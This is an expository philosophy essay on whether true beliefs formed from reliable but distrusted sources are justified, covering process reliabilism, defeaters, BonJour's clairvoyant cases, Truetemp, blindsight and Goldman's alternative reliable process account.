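# Credit for True Beliefs and Outputs from Sources One Has Reason to Distrust

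## Reliable sources, reasons for distrust, and credit

One problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, concerns people who get the truth from an accurate source that they have good reason to think inaccurate. Suppose that Agnes has a perfectly working thermometer outside her kitchen window. A neighbour who repairs instruments for a living and has never misled her tells her that it is broken. The neighbour is honest but has confused it with another thermometer of the same make. The next morning, Agnes sees the needle at 3 degrees and, despite the warning, correctly believes that it is 3 degrees outside.

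Agnes is right, and she relied on a good instrument, but she ignored excellent testimony against it. Philosophers disagree about how these facts affect the standing of her belief. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give reliability, the tendency of a source or process to give true outputs rather than false ones.

### Simple process reliabilism

Process reliabilism holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at this view by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization and confused reasoning lead to error much of the time, and people regard the resulting beliefs as unjustified. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, and people regard those beliefs as justified. Goldman proposed that reliability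 explains the difference. In his first formulation, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, uses "simple process reliabilism" for the stronger claim that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

Goldman wanted to state the conditions for justification without using words such as "evidence", "grounds" or "reason to believe", because a theory that used them would presuppose part of what he hoped to explain. He allowed himself the concepts of truth, causation and frequency. This matters for Agnes because a neighbour's warning is evidence, and a theory that uses only these concepts has no obvious place for it.

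Reliability in this sense is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs that a process produces over some range of cases. If a thermometer is right to within a degree on 98 of 100 winter mornings but on only 70 of 100 summer afternoons, when the sun falls on its casing, it has no single reliability until someone specifies the conditions. Beddor mentions two candidates for the range: circumstances close to the believer's own, and circumstances normal for the process. One must also choose between counting only actual uses and counting uses that might have occurred. If Agnes read a thermometer once and then dropped it, its actual ratio would be either 1 or 0, which is a poor guide to its quality. Goldman left this choice open, on the ground that people ordinarily expect the two figures to agree.

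He also left the required ratio vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the threshold can be below 1 but must be above 0.5, and presumably well above it. Because the threshold can be below 1, a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpses it from far off, and distant glimpses mislead more often.

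Strictly, the reliability that matters belongs to the process that forms a belief, not to an instrument. Goldman, with some hesitation, confined the process to events in the believer's nervous system. For Agnes the process is looking at a dial and believing the reading, and the thermometer's accuracy matters because it affects how often she ends up with a true belief. (Whether to describe the process as reading this thermometer, reading thermometers or reading dials is a separate question, known as the generality problem.) Reasoning and memory work on beliefs a person already has, and cannot be expected to turn falsehoods into truths. For these processes Goldman required only conditional reliability, meaning that enough of the outputs are true when the inputs are true. He also required the input beliefs to be justified.

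If Agnes's way of reading the dial is reliable, simple process reliabilism counts her belief as justified despite the warning, because the warning does not change the proportion of true beliefs her method produces. Goldman recognized this problem and gave the example of Jones, whose trustworthy parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that time are false memories he developed later. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are genuine. Goldman judged that Jones's beliefs are not justified and amended the theory to fit.

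### Externalism and internalism

Process reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that a belief can be justified or count as knowledge partly because of facts the believer has no access to. Internalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two versions of internalism about justification. One ties justification to what a person can discover by reflection or introspection, and the other ties it to the person's mental life, including any part not open to reflection. On both versions, two people who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs.

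Agnes could have a double in another town who sees the same needle position, hears the same words from an equally trusted neighbour and thinks the same thoughts, but whose thermometer really is broken and shows 3 degrees by chance. An internalist must give the same verdict on both women. A simple process reliabilist can hold that Agnes is justified and her double is not, although neither woman could tell by reflection alone which of the two she was. Beddor points out that the reliability of a process usually depends on what the world is like; eyesight would be unreliable in a world full of mirages. Goldman accepted that people can therefore have justified beliefs without knowing that the beliefs are justified. His example was a belief formed long ago on compelling evidence that the believer has since forgotten.

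Externalists need not side with Agnes, however. A theory counts as externalist if it gives external facts some part in justification, even if internal facts also play a part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* lists several externalists, including Robert Nozick and Alvin Plantinga, whose theories allow a person's own negative assessment of a belief to defeat it. Externalists therefore disagree with each other, as well as with internalists, about cases like Agnes's.

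### Five questions about one belief

The temperature alone determines whether Agnes's belief is true, but not whether it is justified, since people can reach truths by bad methods. Goldman imagined a man called Nelson who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is unjustified even though it could not have been false.

Knowledge requires more than true belief, and on most views more than justified true belief. In the standard example, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of its few real barns. He believes he sees a barn, his eyesight is good, and he has no reason to be suspicious, yet many people deny that he knows, because he could so easily have looked at a fake. Some philosophers describe what is missing as safety, which requires that the believer could not easily have formed a false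 belief in a relevantly similar way. This condition alone doesn't take warnings into account, and Agnes meets it better than Henry does, because on most similar mornings the same dial would have given her the truth.

People have epistemic credit when the truth of their beliefs is due to their own abilities and not to luck. Greco (2004) argues in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* that to call someone a knower is, among other things, to give that person credit for getting things right. Other philosophers may want to distinguish credit from knowledge, so it is safer to ask about them separately. Agnes read the dial competently, but someone else built the thermometer, and the stubbornness that helped her this morning would have misled her if the neighbour had been right. Theories of credit differ on how much of her success belongs to her.

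Given what she has to go on, it seems reasonable for Agnes to doubt the reading until she can check it, rather than keep her belief. The orthodox view among both internalists and externalists has been that she therefore does not know the temperature. In *Unreasonable knowledge*, Lasonen Aarnio (2010) argued that externalists should take seriously the possibility that a person can retain knowledge despite strong misleading evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge requires rational belief. Some have concluded that it does not from the example of chicken-sexers, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who reliably sort male from female chicks with no idea how they do it.

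### Four combinations of source and evidence

A source can be reliable or unreliable, and its user can have good reason to trust or distrust it. This gives four situations for Agnes's thermometer.

| | Agnes has good reason to trust it | Agnes has good reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometer is reliable | Accurate readings, no warning | Accurate readings, mistaken warning |
| The thermometer is unreliable | Wrong readings, no warning | Wrong readings, correct warning |

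The headings describe Agnes's evidence, not her attitude. In the story, she has good reason to distrust the thermometer but believes it anyway. The puzzles arise when her evidence about the thermometer conflicts with the facts about it. There is little difficulty when the thermometer is accurate and she has no warning, or when it is broken and she has been warned that it is, because her evidence and the facts agree.

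The "new evil demon problem" concerns an unreliable source that a person has every reason to trust. In Beddor's version, a demon gives a woman named Renée a lifetime of perceptual experiences that are as vivid and orderly as anyone's but are all illusions. Many people feel that if one of these experiences leads Renée to believe that she is looking at a tree, her belief is justified. Simple process reliabilism implies that it is not, because perception in her world almost never yields the truth. Some reliabilists accept this but hold that she has an excuse. Beddor compares her to a driver who goes 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone because the speedometer, which has just failed without any sign, shows 59. The driver has broken the rule but has an excellent excuse.

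Renée's case suggests that reliability is not necessary for justification. Agnes and Jones each have good reason to distrust a reliable source, and their cases also challenge the theory, by suggesting that reliability is not sufficient. Cases of people who have reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that they have it suggest the same.

### Reasons for distrust and how they defeat

A reason for distrust is evidence an agent has, misleading or not, that an output is false or that its source is inaccurate. Agnes might see her neighbours walking about in shirtsleeves, which is direct evidence against the thermometer's reading of 3 degrees. She might instead find a notebook in which a previous owner compared the thermometer with the weather station's figures and recorded a large error on 30 days out of 50. This would give her evidence from the source's track record, its observed successes and failures,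 which she could use without knowing why the errors occurred. Or a technician might tell her that the coil behind the needle has corroded. This would be evidence about the mechanism, the way the source produces its outputs, and it could worry her even if nobody had ever caught the thermometer in an error.

A defeater is something that removes or reduces a belief's justification, and philosophers sort defeaters by what they attack. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates two kinds with swans. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. The listener believes Herbert, but then Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater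 because it attacks the connection between Herbert's saying something and its being true. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert could still be right by accident.

The shirtsleeves are a rebutting defeater for Agnes's belief. The neighbour's warning is an undercutting defeater, since it gives her no reason to think the temperature isn't 3 degrees. Evidence about a mechanism or a track record is usually undercutting too, but a bad enough record can also rebut. If a frost alarm gives the wrong answer nine times in ten, on frosty and mild nights alike, its signal is evidence that there is no frost.

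Higher-order evidence concerns how well a person has formed a belief or judged the evidence for it. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He lowers his confidence until he can recheck his reasoning, although his lack of sleep has no direct bearing on the patient's illness. A rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same chart would have no reason to doubt the diagnosis on learning that the resident had not slept, so the force of the evidence depends on whose thinking it concerns.

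The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes an important difference between this case and undercutting, which it resembles. A person who learns that a red lamp lit a red-looking wall can still see that his original belief was a proper response to the evidence he had, whereas the resident cannot be sure even of that. Philosophers also dispute whether higher-order evidence defeats anything. Suppose a pilot correctly works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen means pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers hold that she must become much less confident, since it would be reckless to fly on. Others answer that the gauges support her conclusion as strongly as before, and that the state of her brain does not affect how much fuel she has.

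Defeat can be partial, and further evidence can undo it. If Agnes learned that her neighbour had been thinking of a different thermometer, she would recover her justification for believing the reading, even though he had warned her. It also matters whether the person has encountered the misleading evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a witness who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother, a compulsive liar, is telling people that Tom was abroad and that his twin did it. If the witness never hears her, many would grant that he knows Tom is the thief. If he does hear her, and has no reason to think she is a liar, he appears to lose his justification. The problem of the distrusted but reliable source is like the second case, because the agent has the misleading evidence.

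### Sources that may have no beliefs

Process reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, so it does not apply directly to the output of a system without beliefs. Thermometers have no beliefs, and it is an open question whether more complex systems do, such as language models, which are programs that produce text in answer to questions. A system without beliefs can still be reliable. Beddor introduces reliability with a vending machine that tends to deliver the item the customer selected, and remarks that people might say a perfectly accurate thermometer "knows" the temperature, though only as a metaphor. We can ask whether such a system's output is true and how often outputs of that sort are true. Questions about justification, knowledge and reasonableness then apply mainly to the user, who decides whether to believe the output and usually has the reason for distrust. Credit is harder to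 assign, because the success may be due to the user's good judgment in relying on the system, the skill of the people who built it, or luck. Some systems also output an estimate of how likely they are to be right, but these estimates have their own success rate, and a user can have reason to distrust them too.

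## Believers who are right but have grounds to doubt their source

Agnes could see her thermometer, but philosophers have also imagined people whose true beliefs come from a source inside their own heads that they have never checked, or have strong reason to think does not exist. The best known are four clairvoyants whom Laurence BonJour introduced in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) and discussed again in his book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985).

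BonJour's main target was the philosopher David Armstrong, who had compared people with perceptual knowledge to good thermometers. On Armstrong's view, the laws of nature connect a perceiver's belief to the fact that makes it true, much as they connect a thermometer's reading to the temperature, and the perceiver need not know that this connection exists. Zalabardo (2006) explains in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that ordinary eyesight is a poor test of this view because we tend to assume that people who use their eyes also have good reason to trust them. BonJour chose clairvoyance because he wanted a case in which the believer obviously has no such reason.

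### Four clairvoyants

All four correctly believe that the President is in New York City. Each belief comes from a clairvoyant power that is completely reliable under the conditions at the time, but their evidence differs.

- Samantha believes she is clairvoyant, with no reason for or against thinking so. She also has a great deal of evidence that the President is somewhere else, since news reports and apparently live television pictures place him in Washington. (Officials have staged a hoax because of an assassination threat.)
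- Casper also believes, for no reason, that he is clairvoyant. He has tried to confirm it many times, and each time his clairvoyant belief seemed to turn out false. In some of these trials the conditions were wrong for his power, and in others he had false information about the result.
- Maud believes in her power for no reason too. Her friends and relatives have presented her with masses of apparently good scientific evidence that nobody could have it.
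- Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, none about whether he has it, and none, apart from the belief that comes to him, about where the President is.

Samantha has a rebutting defeater, because her evidence is that the President is not in New York. Casper and Maud have undercutting defeaters. Casper's doubt should come from a poor track record, and Maud's from the lack, as far as she can tell from the science, of any mechanism by which news of a distant President could reach her mind. A long run of successes would do much to answer Casper's doubt. Maud would still have to ask whether her own successes were more likely to be coincidences than exceptions to everything her friends had shown her.

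BonJour used the cases of Samantha, Casper and Maud to get externalists to add conditions to reliability, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha's case suggests that a reliable belief is not justified if the person has cogent reasons to think it false. Casper's and Maud's cases suggest that the same is true if the person has cogent reasons to think that beliefs of that kind are unreliable. An externalist can accept both conditions and still hold that reliability is enough when the believer has no evidence against the belief or its source. Norman, as BonJour describes him, is reliable and has no such evidence, so the argument against externalism depends on his case.

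### From irrationality to lack of justification

The argument can be put in six steps.

1. A belief is justified only if it is reasonable and responsible for the person to accept it, judged from that person's own point of view.
2. Responsible believers reflect critically on their beliefs, and this rules out believing things that, as far as they know, they have no reliable way of finding out.
3. Suppose Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. He has no reason to think so, so this opinion is itself irrational and cannot support his belief about the President.
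4. Suppose instead that he does not think he is clairvoyant. Then, as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to give up the belief as an unfounded hunch.
5. Either way, his belief is irrational from his own point of view, and the reliability of a power he knows nothing about cannot make up for that.
6. His belief is therefore unjustified, and because knowledge requires justification, he does not know where the President is.

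BonJour grants that someone who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, as Agnes uses her thermometer, and form justified beliefs about the President by listening to him. But Norman has no access to what that observer knows, so BonJour thinks the externalist credits him with a justification that only the observer has.

BonJour supports the fifth step with a bet. Suppose Norman also believes that the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that makes this reasonable but is too weak for knowledge. He must stake a very large sum, or even his life, on one of the two beliefs. BonJour says the rational choice is the belief about the Attorney General. If reliability were enough for knowledge, it would be more rational for Norman to act on something he merely had decent evidence for than on something he knew.

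I think most people would agree about the bet. But an externalist can agree too, and reply that it shows which action is reasonable for Norman, not whether his belief is justified. The bet counts against externalism only if a justified belief must also be reasonable to act on, which is close to what the first step already assumes. Wallis replies differently in *Internalism and Irrationality*, doubting that we would still call Norman's choice irrational if we knew that his psychology compels him to rank his clairvoyant beliefs highest and that they are in fact always true.

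Wallis also objects to the fourth step. A man with no beliefs about how he came to think that the President is in New York has not thereby concluded that he had no way of finding out. He would have to reflect first. BonJour can answer that Norman ought to reflect, but then the argument relies heavily on the duty in the second step.

Using clairvoyance as the example may also affect our judgment. Many readers are convinced that clairvoyance does not exist and that evidence against it is easy to find. Zalabardo argues that they may be unable to set this conviction aside when BonJour tells them to, and so may judge Norman as if he were ignoring evidence that they have. BonJour chose clairvoyance to stop readers from assuming that the believer has good evidence, but it may lead them to assume that the believer has evidence against clairvoyance.

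### Truetemp

Keith Lehrer's Truetemp (1990) gets his beliefs about the temperature from an implanted device rather than a paranormal power. In Beddor's version, a surgeon secretly implants the device, called a Tempucomp, during what Truetemp expects to be routine brain surgery. It has a very accurate thermometer on his scalp and a small computer in his brain that turns the readings into thoughts. Truetemp leaves the hospital knowing nothing about it. When the thought strikes him that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, he believes it without checking.

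Truetemp is right for the same sort of reason that a thermometer is, so he fits Armstrong's comparison almost literally. Lehrer still judged that his belief falls short of knowledge. The exact figure helps explain why, since hardly anyone can feel the temperature to a tenth of a degree and Truetemp has no reason to think he is an exception.

### Does Norman really lack counterevidence?

Alvin Goldman replied in 1986 that it is hard to imagine Norman having no evidence either way. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would expect to have noticed that he often had beliefs he could not explain, and that they usually turned out true when he checked them in other ways. Nothing like this has happened, so he should conclude that he is probably not clairvoyant. If Goldman is right, an adult Norman is much more like Maud than BonJour intended, and reliabilists can treat both cases the same way.

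The reasoning works best if the power is new or seldom active. If Norman has had hunches every week for years and never checked them, the lack of confirmations is partly his own doing and so is weaker evidence.

Moon's *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had* gives a version that does not depend on missing signs. Ordinary adults have a rough idea of what they, and human beings in general, can find out. Someone eating lunch at home who is asked where the President is will normally realize that she is in no position to tell. An adult with this background knowledge who finds himself sure that the President is in New York should wonder how he could know. Truetemp should likewise wonder how he could know that the temperature is 74.5 degrees.

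One way to test this explanation is to consider a believer who lacks the background knowledge, such as Beddor's Baby Norman. Lying in his crib, he believes that his mother is standing over him, that the dog is barking, and that his father is in the kitchen. The first belief comes from sight, the second from hearing, and the third from a reliable clairvoyant power. He is too young to have noticed a lack of confirmations, or to know what people can and cannot do. Beddor is inclined to say that the belief about his father is justified, and thinks it is at least in better standing than the adult's belief. Moon had earlier described a blindfolded six-month-old who reaches for a moving ball that he tracks by clairvoyance. It seems to Moon that this baby knows the ball is moving.

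In *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, Graham (2014) imagines Norman as a four-year-old whose true beliefs about the President have no effect on anything else he thinks or does. Graham thinks nearly everyone will call these beliefs unjustified, and agrees with Jack Lyons that this is because they lack any justification at all, with no defeater involved.

I doubt that the two sides are judging the same thing. Moon's baby acts on his beliefs and gets some confirmation when he grasps the ball. Graham's boy does not act on his beliefs and gets no confirmation, and no one has explained why a small child would have opinions about the President. If the baby didn't act on his beliefs either, or if the boy used his to find his way around, the two sides' verdicts might well be closer.

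### Where the power came from

Lyons's own proposal, in *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009), concerns where a belief comes from. He observes that some beliefs seem to need an argument. If a freak mutation reliably caused someone to believe the correct figure for the diameter of the moon, with no measurement or testimony behind it, few people would call the belief justified. Lyons therefore says that reliability is enough to justify a belief not based on other beliefs only when the belief comes from what he calls a primal system. The person must be unable to introspect a train of reasoning from earlier beliefs to the system's outputs, and the system must have developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints. Human vision meets both conditions. Norman's clairvoyance fails the second if, as Lyons supposes, it came from something like radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank,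 and the Tempucomp fails it too.

To support this, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, a member of an alien species that has evolved clairvoyance. Its members have organs that pick up faint energy signals from distant events, and the ability develops in them as sight does in us. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether his clairvoyance is reliable. He believes a hunch about where his own president is. Lyons thinks that Nyrmoon is justified although Norman is not, and this seems right.

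It also seems to be a problem for Goldman, since Nyrmoon and Norman could have the same thoughts and experiences. If Norman's background beliefs give him a defeater, Nyrmoon's should too. Harmen Ghijsen answers, and Beddor agrees, that we naturally imagine Nyrmoon with a different background. He has presumably used his power all his life, has picked up evidence that it works, and lives among others who have it. If we imagine instead that he has had no such evidence, and perhaps has been told that anyone who claims to be clairvoyant is a fraud, it is much less obvious that he is justified.

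Beddor tests the requirement about origins more directly with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon. A birth defect leaves her without her relatives' clairvoyance, but an hour after her birth she is exposed to radioactive waste and, by pure luck, develops a more reliable clairvoyance than theirs. On Lyons's theory, Nyrmoon is justified and Noramoon is not. Beddor is inclined to say that the two are equally justified, and it is hard to see why an accident in Noramoon's first hour of life should count against her permanently.

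Graham objects to the requirement from the opposite direction, using the case of a boy called Norco. A random genetic mutation before birth lies dormant for years, then gives Norco exactly the power Norman has. Because the mutation is innate, Lyons's theory counts Norco's beliefs as justified. But by then Norco could be a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Norman, differing only in when the mutation happened.

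Graham suggests a better reason for caring about origins. Natural selection and learning both preserve abilities because of their good effects. We have eyesight partly because it reliably gives us true beliefs, whereas Norman's and Norco's powers are reliable by accident. Graham's account therefore treats the two boys alike. But it doesn't help with Noramoon, whose power also began by accident. Anyone who shares Beddor's judgment about her will think Graham's account is too strict as well.

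### Integration with other abilities

John Greco, who treats knowledge as credit for true belief, requires that a justified belief come from stable, reliable dispositions that form part of the person's cognitive character. A disposition belongs to that character only if it is well integrated with the others. Truetemp's device fails this test on the day he leaves hospital. Noramoon, who has had her power since she was an hour old, can pass it, and so can Nyrmoon. Baby Norman's clairvoyance seems about as well integrated as his sight, though in a baby neither may be very well integrated.

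It is hard to say what integration consists in. Greco mentions the range of a disposition's outputs and how far they bear on the person's other beliefs. But Beddor points out that Norman could have a clairvoyant belief every day about some distant person or object, and that none of these beliefs need conflict with anything he learns by other means. Norman would then seem to meet the requirement, at least on an undemanding reading. Greco also says that a well-integrated disposition responds to counterevidence, and that this would rule out Norman's belief. If so, Norman's counterevidence explains why his belief is ruled out, which was Goldman's point.

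Ghijsen argued in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) that the existing reliabilist replies to the two cases all fail, and proposed an account based on higher-order defeat. On his view, a properly working human mind has ways of dealing with counterevidence that would make Norman give up the belief. I think some explanation of this kind is the most promising for adults. It covers both Norman and Truetemp, and it allows Noramoon to be justified whatever happened to her at birth. It does not settle what to say about a Norman who truly has no evidence, if we can imagine one. Reliabilists would also still need an account of what a defeater is, and many of them want one that does not take the idea of evidence for granted.

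Internalists also need an answer to the Norman case. Many of them hold that if something seems true to a person, the person has some justification for believing it. Lyons imagines suddenly having an experience like a shark's sense of electric fields, which makes it seem to him that an object about his own size is behind a wall. He does not think he would be justified in believing this, and Moon concludes that such cases challenge these internalists as much as they challenge reliabilists.

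### Bodily awareness and the duty to reflect

BonJour meant his demand to be general. Externalists can respond by restricting their theory to sense perception and introspection, leaving out clairvoyance. BonJour asks why reliability should be enough for perceptual and introspective beliefs if it is not enough for Norman's. Externalists can also argue that people cannot help having perceptual beliefs, so it makes no sense to call people irresponsible for having them. BonJour replies that over time people could at least decline to reason from such beliefs or act on them.

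Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, objects that this demand would condemn plainly acceptable beliefs. Receptors in the muscles and joints let people tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, but most people have never heard of these receptors. Many think there are only five senses, which would rule this one out. They have never reflected critically on how they know the position of their limbs and could not explain it if asked. Yet it would be absurd to call them irresponsible for believing that their legs are apart.

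This seems a good objection to the duty in the second step of BonJour's argument. It is less effective against a milder demand, that people have evidence of a source's reliability whether or not they have ever thought about it. Matthias Steup and others have defended something like this for perception. A man who thinks he sees a goldfinch could, if he asked himself, remember that things which looked like birds have very rarely turned out to be something else. Adults have similar evidence about their sense of where their limbs are, because they have often looked down and found their legs where they felt them to be, but Norman has no such evidence about his clairvoyance.

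Moon tests the milder demand with the case of Ned, a healthy six-month-old whose eyes follow a moving ball. Ned seems to know that the ball is moving. He almost certainly has no memories that amount to evidence of good eyesight, and even if he did, he could not use them to form a belief that his sight is reliable. Moon concludes that evidence of reliability is not a general requirement. Norman needs it only because he has other beliefs that count against his power, and Ned has no such beliefs. Defenders of the requirement could deny that infants have justified beliefs, but that would be a serious drawback of their view.

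### Blindsight

Clairvoyants and implanted thermometers are invented cases, but some people with brain damage do get accurate information without being aware of how they get it. When an injury destroys part of the primary visual cortex, the patient loses sight in the corresponding part of the visual field. Some of these patients say they see nothing there, but when experimenters insist that they guess, their guesses are right more often than chance would predict. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this blindsight in the 1970s.

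Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, tested a patient known as G.Y., who had lost much of the visual cortex on one side. On each trial, G.Y. said whether a faint pattern of stripes had appeared in his blind field, then placed a small or a large bet on his answer. He was right on about 70% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing, but he placed the large bet on only 48% of his correct answers.

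G.Y.'s accuracy would have earned him more if he had bet high more often, so he behaved rather as BonJour thinks Norman should when money is at stake. (Low bets are not conclusive evidence that he was unaware, since someone who dislikes losing may bet low on an answer he is fairly confident of.)

G.Y. differs from Norman in other ways. Norman is never wrong in the right conditions, while G.Y. was wrong about three times in ten. G.Y. answered because he had to, and a person who regards an answer as a guess need not believe it. If he doesn't, there is no belief for a theory of justification to assess. Researchers had also been testing G.Y. for years, so he could have had a track record to go on. The "superblindsighter" whom Ned Block imagined in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995) is more like Norman. This patient has learned to guess without prompting, so that the right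 answer about his blind field simply comes to him.

Suppose a patient who had never been tested began to believe such answers. His ability would come from what was left of an ordinary human visual system. That is a much more respectable origin than Norman's ability has, and Graham reports that Lyons thinks people with blindsight can have justified beliefs of this kind. On Goldman's and Moon's approach, the patient would have a strong reason for distrust, because his own experience and his doctors' diagnosis would both indicate that he was blind there. He could overcome that reason by finding out how often he had been right.

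## How a reason for distrust could remove justification on a reliabilist view

Goldman and Beddor say that Norman's belief is unjustified because he has a defeater, but a reliabilist still has to explain how a defeater can remove justification from a reliably produced belief. Beddor illustrates the problem with the case of Dina, who sees a red-looking sculpture at an exhibition and believes that it is red. Steph, who works at the museum, then tells her that the sculpture is white and that the artist has hidden red lights around it. Steph is usually reliable, but this time she is mistaken. The sculpture is red, the lighting is normal and Dina's eyesight is good. Dina ignores Steph and keeps her belief.

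Most people judge that Dina was justified before Steph spoke and not afterwards. But simple process reliabilism implies that she is still justified, as it did with Agnes, because Steph's remark did not make Dina's eyesight less reliable.

The usual response divides the theory in two. A reliable process gives a belief prima facie justification, which holds unless something defeats it. If nothing does, the belief is justified outright. This allows the right verdict on Dina, but "defeat" is an epistemic term, like "evidence", and Goldman wanted to do without such terms. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, gives one motive for avoiding them. If justification consists entirely of non-epistemic facts, it is clear why two beliefs alike in all those facts cannot differ in justification.

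Some reliabilists prefer to deny that warnings like Steph's defeat justification. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025), a manuscript by Bar Luzon and Richard Roth, gives two reasons against this. First, if Dina may go on believing that the sculpture is red, she may presumably also conclude that Steph is wrong about the lights, even though she hasn't checked them. Second, people always have more evidence than they can attend to. If ignoring a new warning did not undermine a belief's justification, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with attending only to the favourable part of the evidence one already has.

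### Goldman's alternative process

Goldman proposed in 1979 that whether a belief is justified depends partly on processes the believer did not use. On his account, a belief is defeated if and only if the believer had available some reliable or conditionally reliable process that would have led her not to hold the belief if she had used it in addition to the one she did use. Jack Lyons, who also defends this view, calls it the alternative reliable process account.

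In the museum, Dina used vision, but she could also have believed what Steph told her. Believing Steph is a reliable process because Steph is usually right, and it would have led Dina to stop believing that the sculpture was red. Her belief is therefore defeated. The account explains how even a false warning can defeat a belief, since what matters is how often such testimony is true. It also appears to use no epistemic terms.

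The account's implications depend heavily on which processes count as "available". Jonathan Kvanvig objected that if you know something and a competent person disagrees with you, you could always have asked that person and believed the answer, so the account would seem to imply that your belief is defeated even if you have never spoken to each other. But Goldman had already said that he meant processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it, not gathering new evidence. Dina has already heard Steph, so she needs no new evidence.

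### Warnings that fail and processes nobody should use

Suppose that as soon as Steph has spoken, the curator, Cora, tells Dina that Steph is thinking of a different exhibit. Beddor calls this case Double Testimony. Cora has discredited Steph's warning, so Dina seems to regain at least some of her justification, but on Goldman's account she regains none. Steph is still generally reliable, and Dina could still take her word, which would make her give up the belief. Dina could also use a better process that takes Cora's correction into account, but this does not restore her justification, because Goldman's account requires only that some reliable process would have led her to drop the belief.

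A second counterexample, Thinking About Unger, involves no warning. Harry sees a tree in good light and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised anyone to believe in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic. He also admires the Unger of 1975 so much that he suspends judgment whenever he realizes that Unger would have told him to. Harry isn't thinking about Unger now, but if he were, he would correctly predict Unger's advice and suspend judgment about the tree. Goldman's account therefore implies that Harry's belief is defeated, though he has no reason to doubt his eyes. It also implies that if Dina had the same talent and admiration, her belief about the sculpture would have been defeated before Steph said anything.

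Beddor points out that predicting Unger's advice and then following it can be described as a single process, which results in an attitude towards the tree. This is a reply to the objection that Harry's talent concerns the wrong subject, since it produces beliefs about Unger and not about trees. To meet the further objection that a process leading only to suspended judgment is not reliable, because it never reaches a truth, he invents Shmunger, who has true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Copying Shmunger is a very reliable process overall, and it would still lead someone to suspend judgment about the tree.

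Requiring the alternative process to be reliable about the subject of the belief does not help much either. If the subject is trees, we can imagine a sceptic who is reliable about trees in general and doubts only birches seen from a certain angle. Narrowing the subject to exclude this sceptic risks excluding Steph too, because she is wrong about the sculpture Dina is looking at.

In both of these examples, the account treats a belief as defeated when it is not. Beddor also described a case that seemed to show the opposite fault. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening, and he believes her. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that the search has been cancelled. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything Victor says. It seems that no process available to Clarence would make him give up his belief, yet Victor's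 testimony surely defeats it. Beddor has since become less sure of this case. If Clarence is incapable of believing Victor, perhaps it is wrong to say that he ought to. If he is able to believe Victor but hatred stops him, then a version of the account that refers to his abilities, and not to what would have happened, can give the right result.

Another difficulty concerns which beliefs the alternative process can use. Suppose that nobody has warned Dina, but she believes for no reason that there are red lights above the sculpture. Reasoning from that belief would lead her to doubt the colour, and the reasoning is conditionally reliable, since it leads to truths if it starts from truths. But she should give up the belief about the lights instead. To get this result, Goldman would have to allow only justified beliefs in the alternative process. His theory would then explain justification by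 the absence of defeaters, and defeaters by justification. In *Reasons for Reliabilism*, Beddor credits this objection to Richard Fumerton (1988).

An obvious repair for Harry's case is to say that a belief is defeated only if the believer could *and should* have used the other process. Dina should have listened to Steph, and Harry had no obligation to consult an imaginary sceptic. This seems true, but the "should" has to mean something like "should, given her reasons for belief", rather than a moral or practical "should". If someone offered Harry a large prize for working out what Unger would say, he would have an excellent practical reason to do it, but his belief in the tree would be just as well justified until he did. Reasons for belief, however, are part of what reliabilists hoped to explain. A reliabilist who is willing to leave that "should" unexplained can accept the repair and still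 hold that justification requires a reliable process. Goldman would lose much more by accepting it, because he would be giving up the aim that led him to avoid such terms.

### Whether ignoring a warning changes the process

Another reply is that Dina's process did change. Before the warning she was using vision, and afterwards she was using vision while ignoring testimony that it was misleading her. Attendants who give such warnings are usually right, so people who ignore them usually end up with false beliefs. Tim Loughrist (2021) defends a version of this reply. Jan Constantin (2020) argues that when someone acquires a defeater, their belief comes to be based on a new process, which compares the support for the belief with the support for the defeater.

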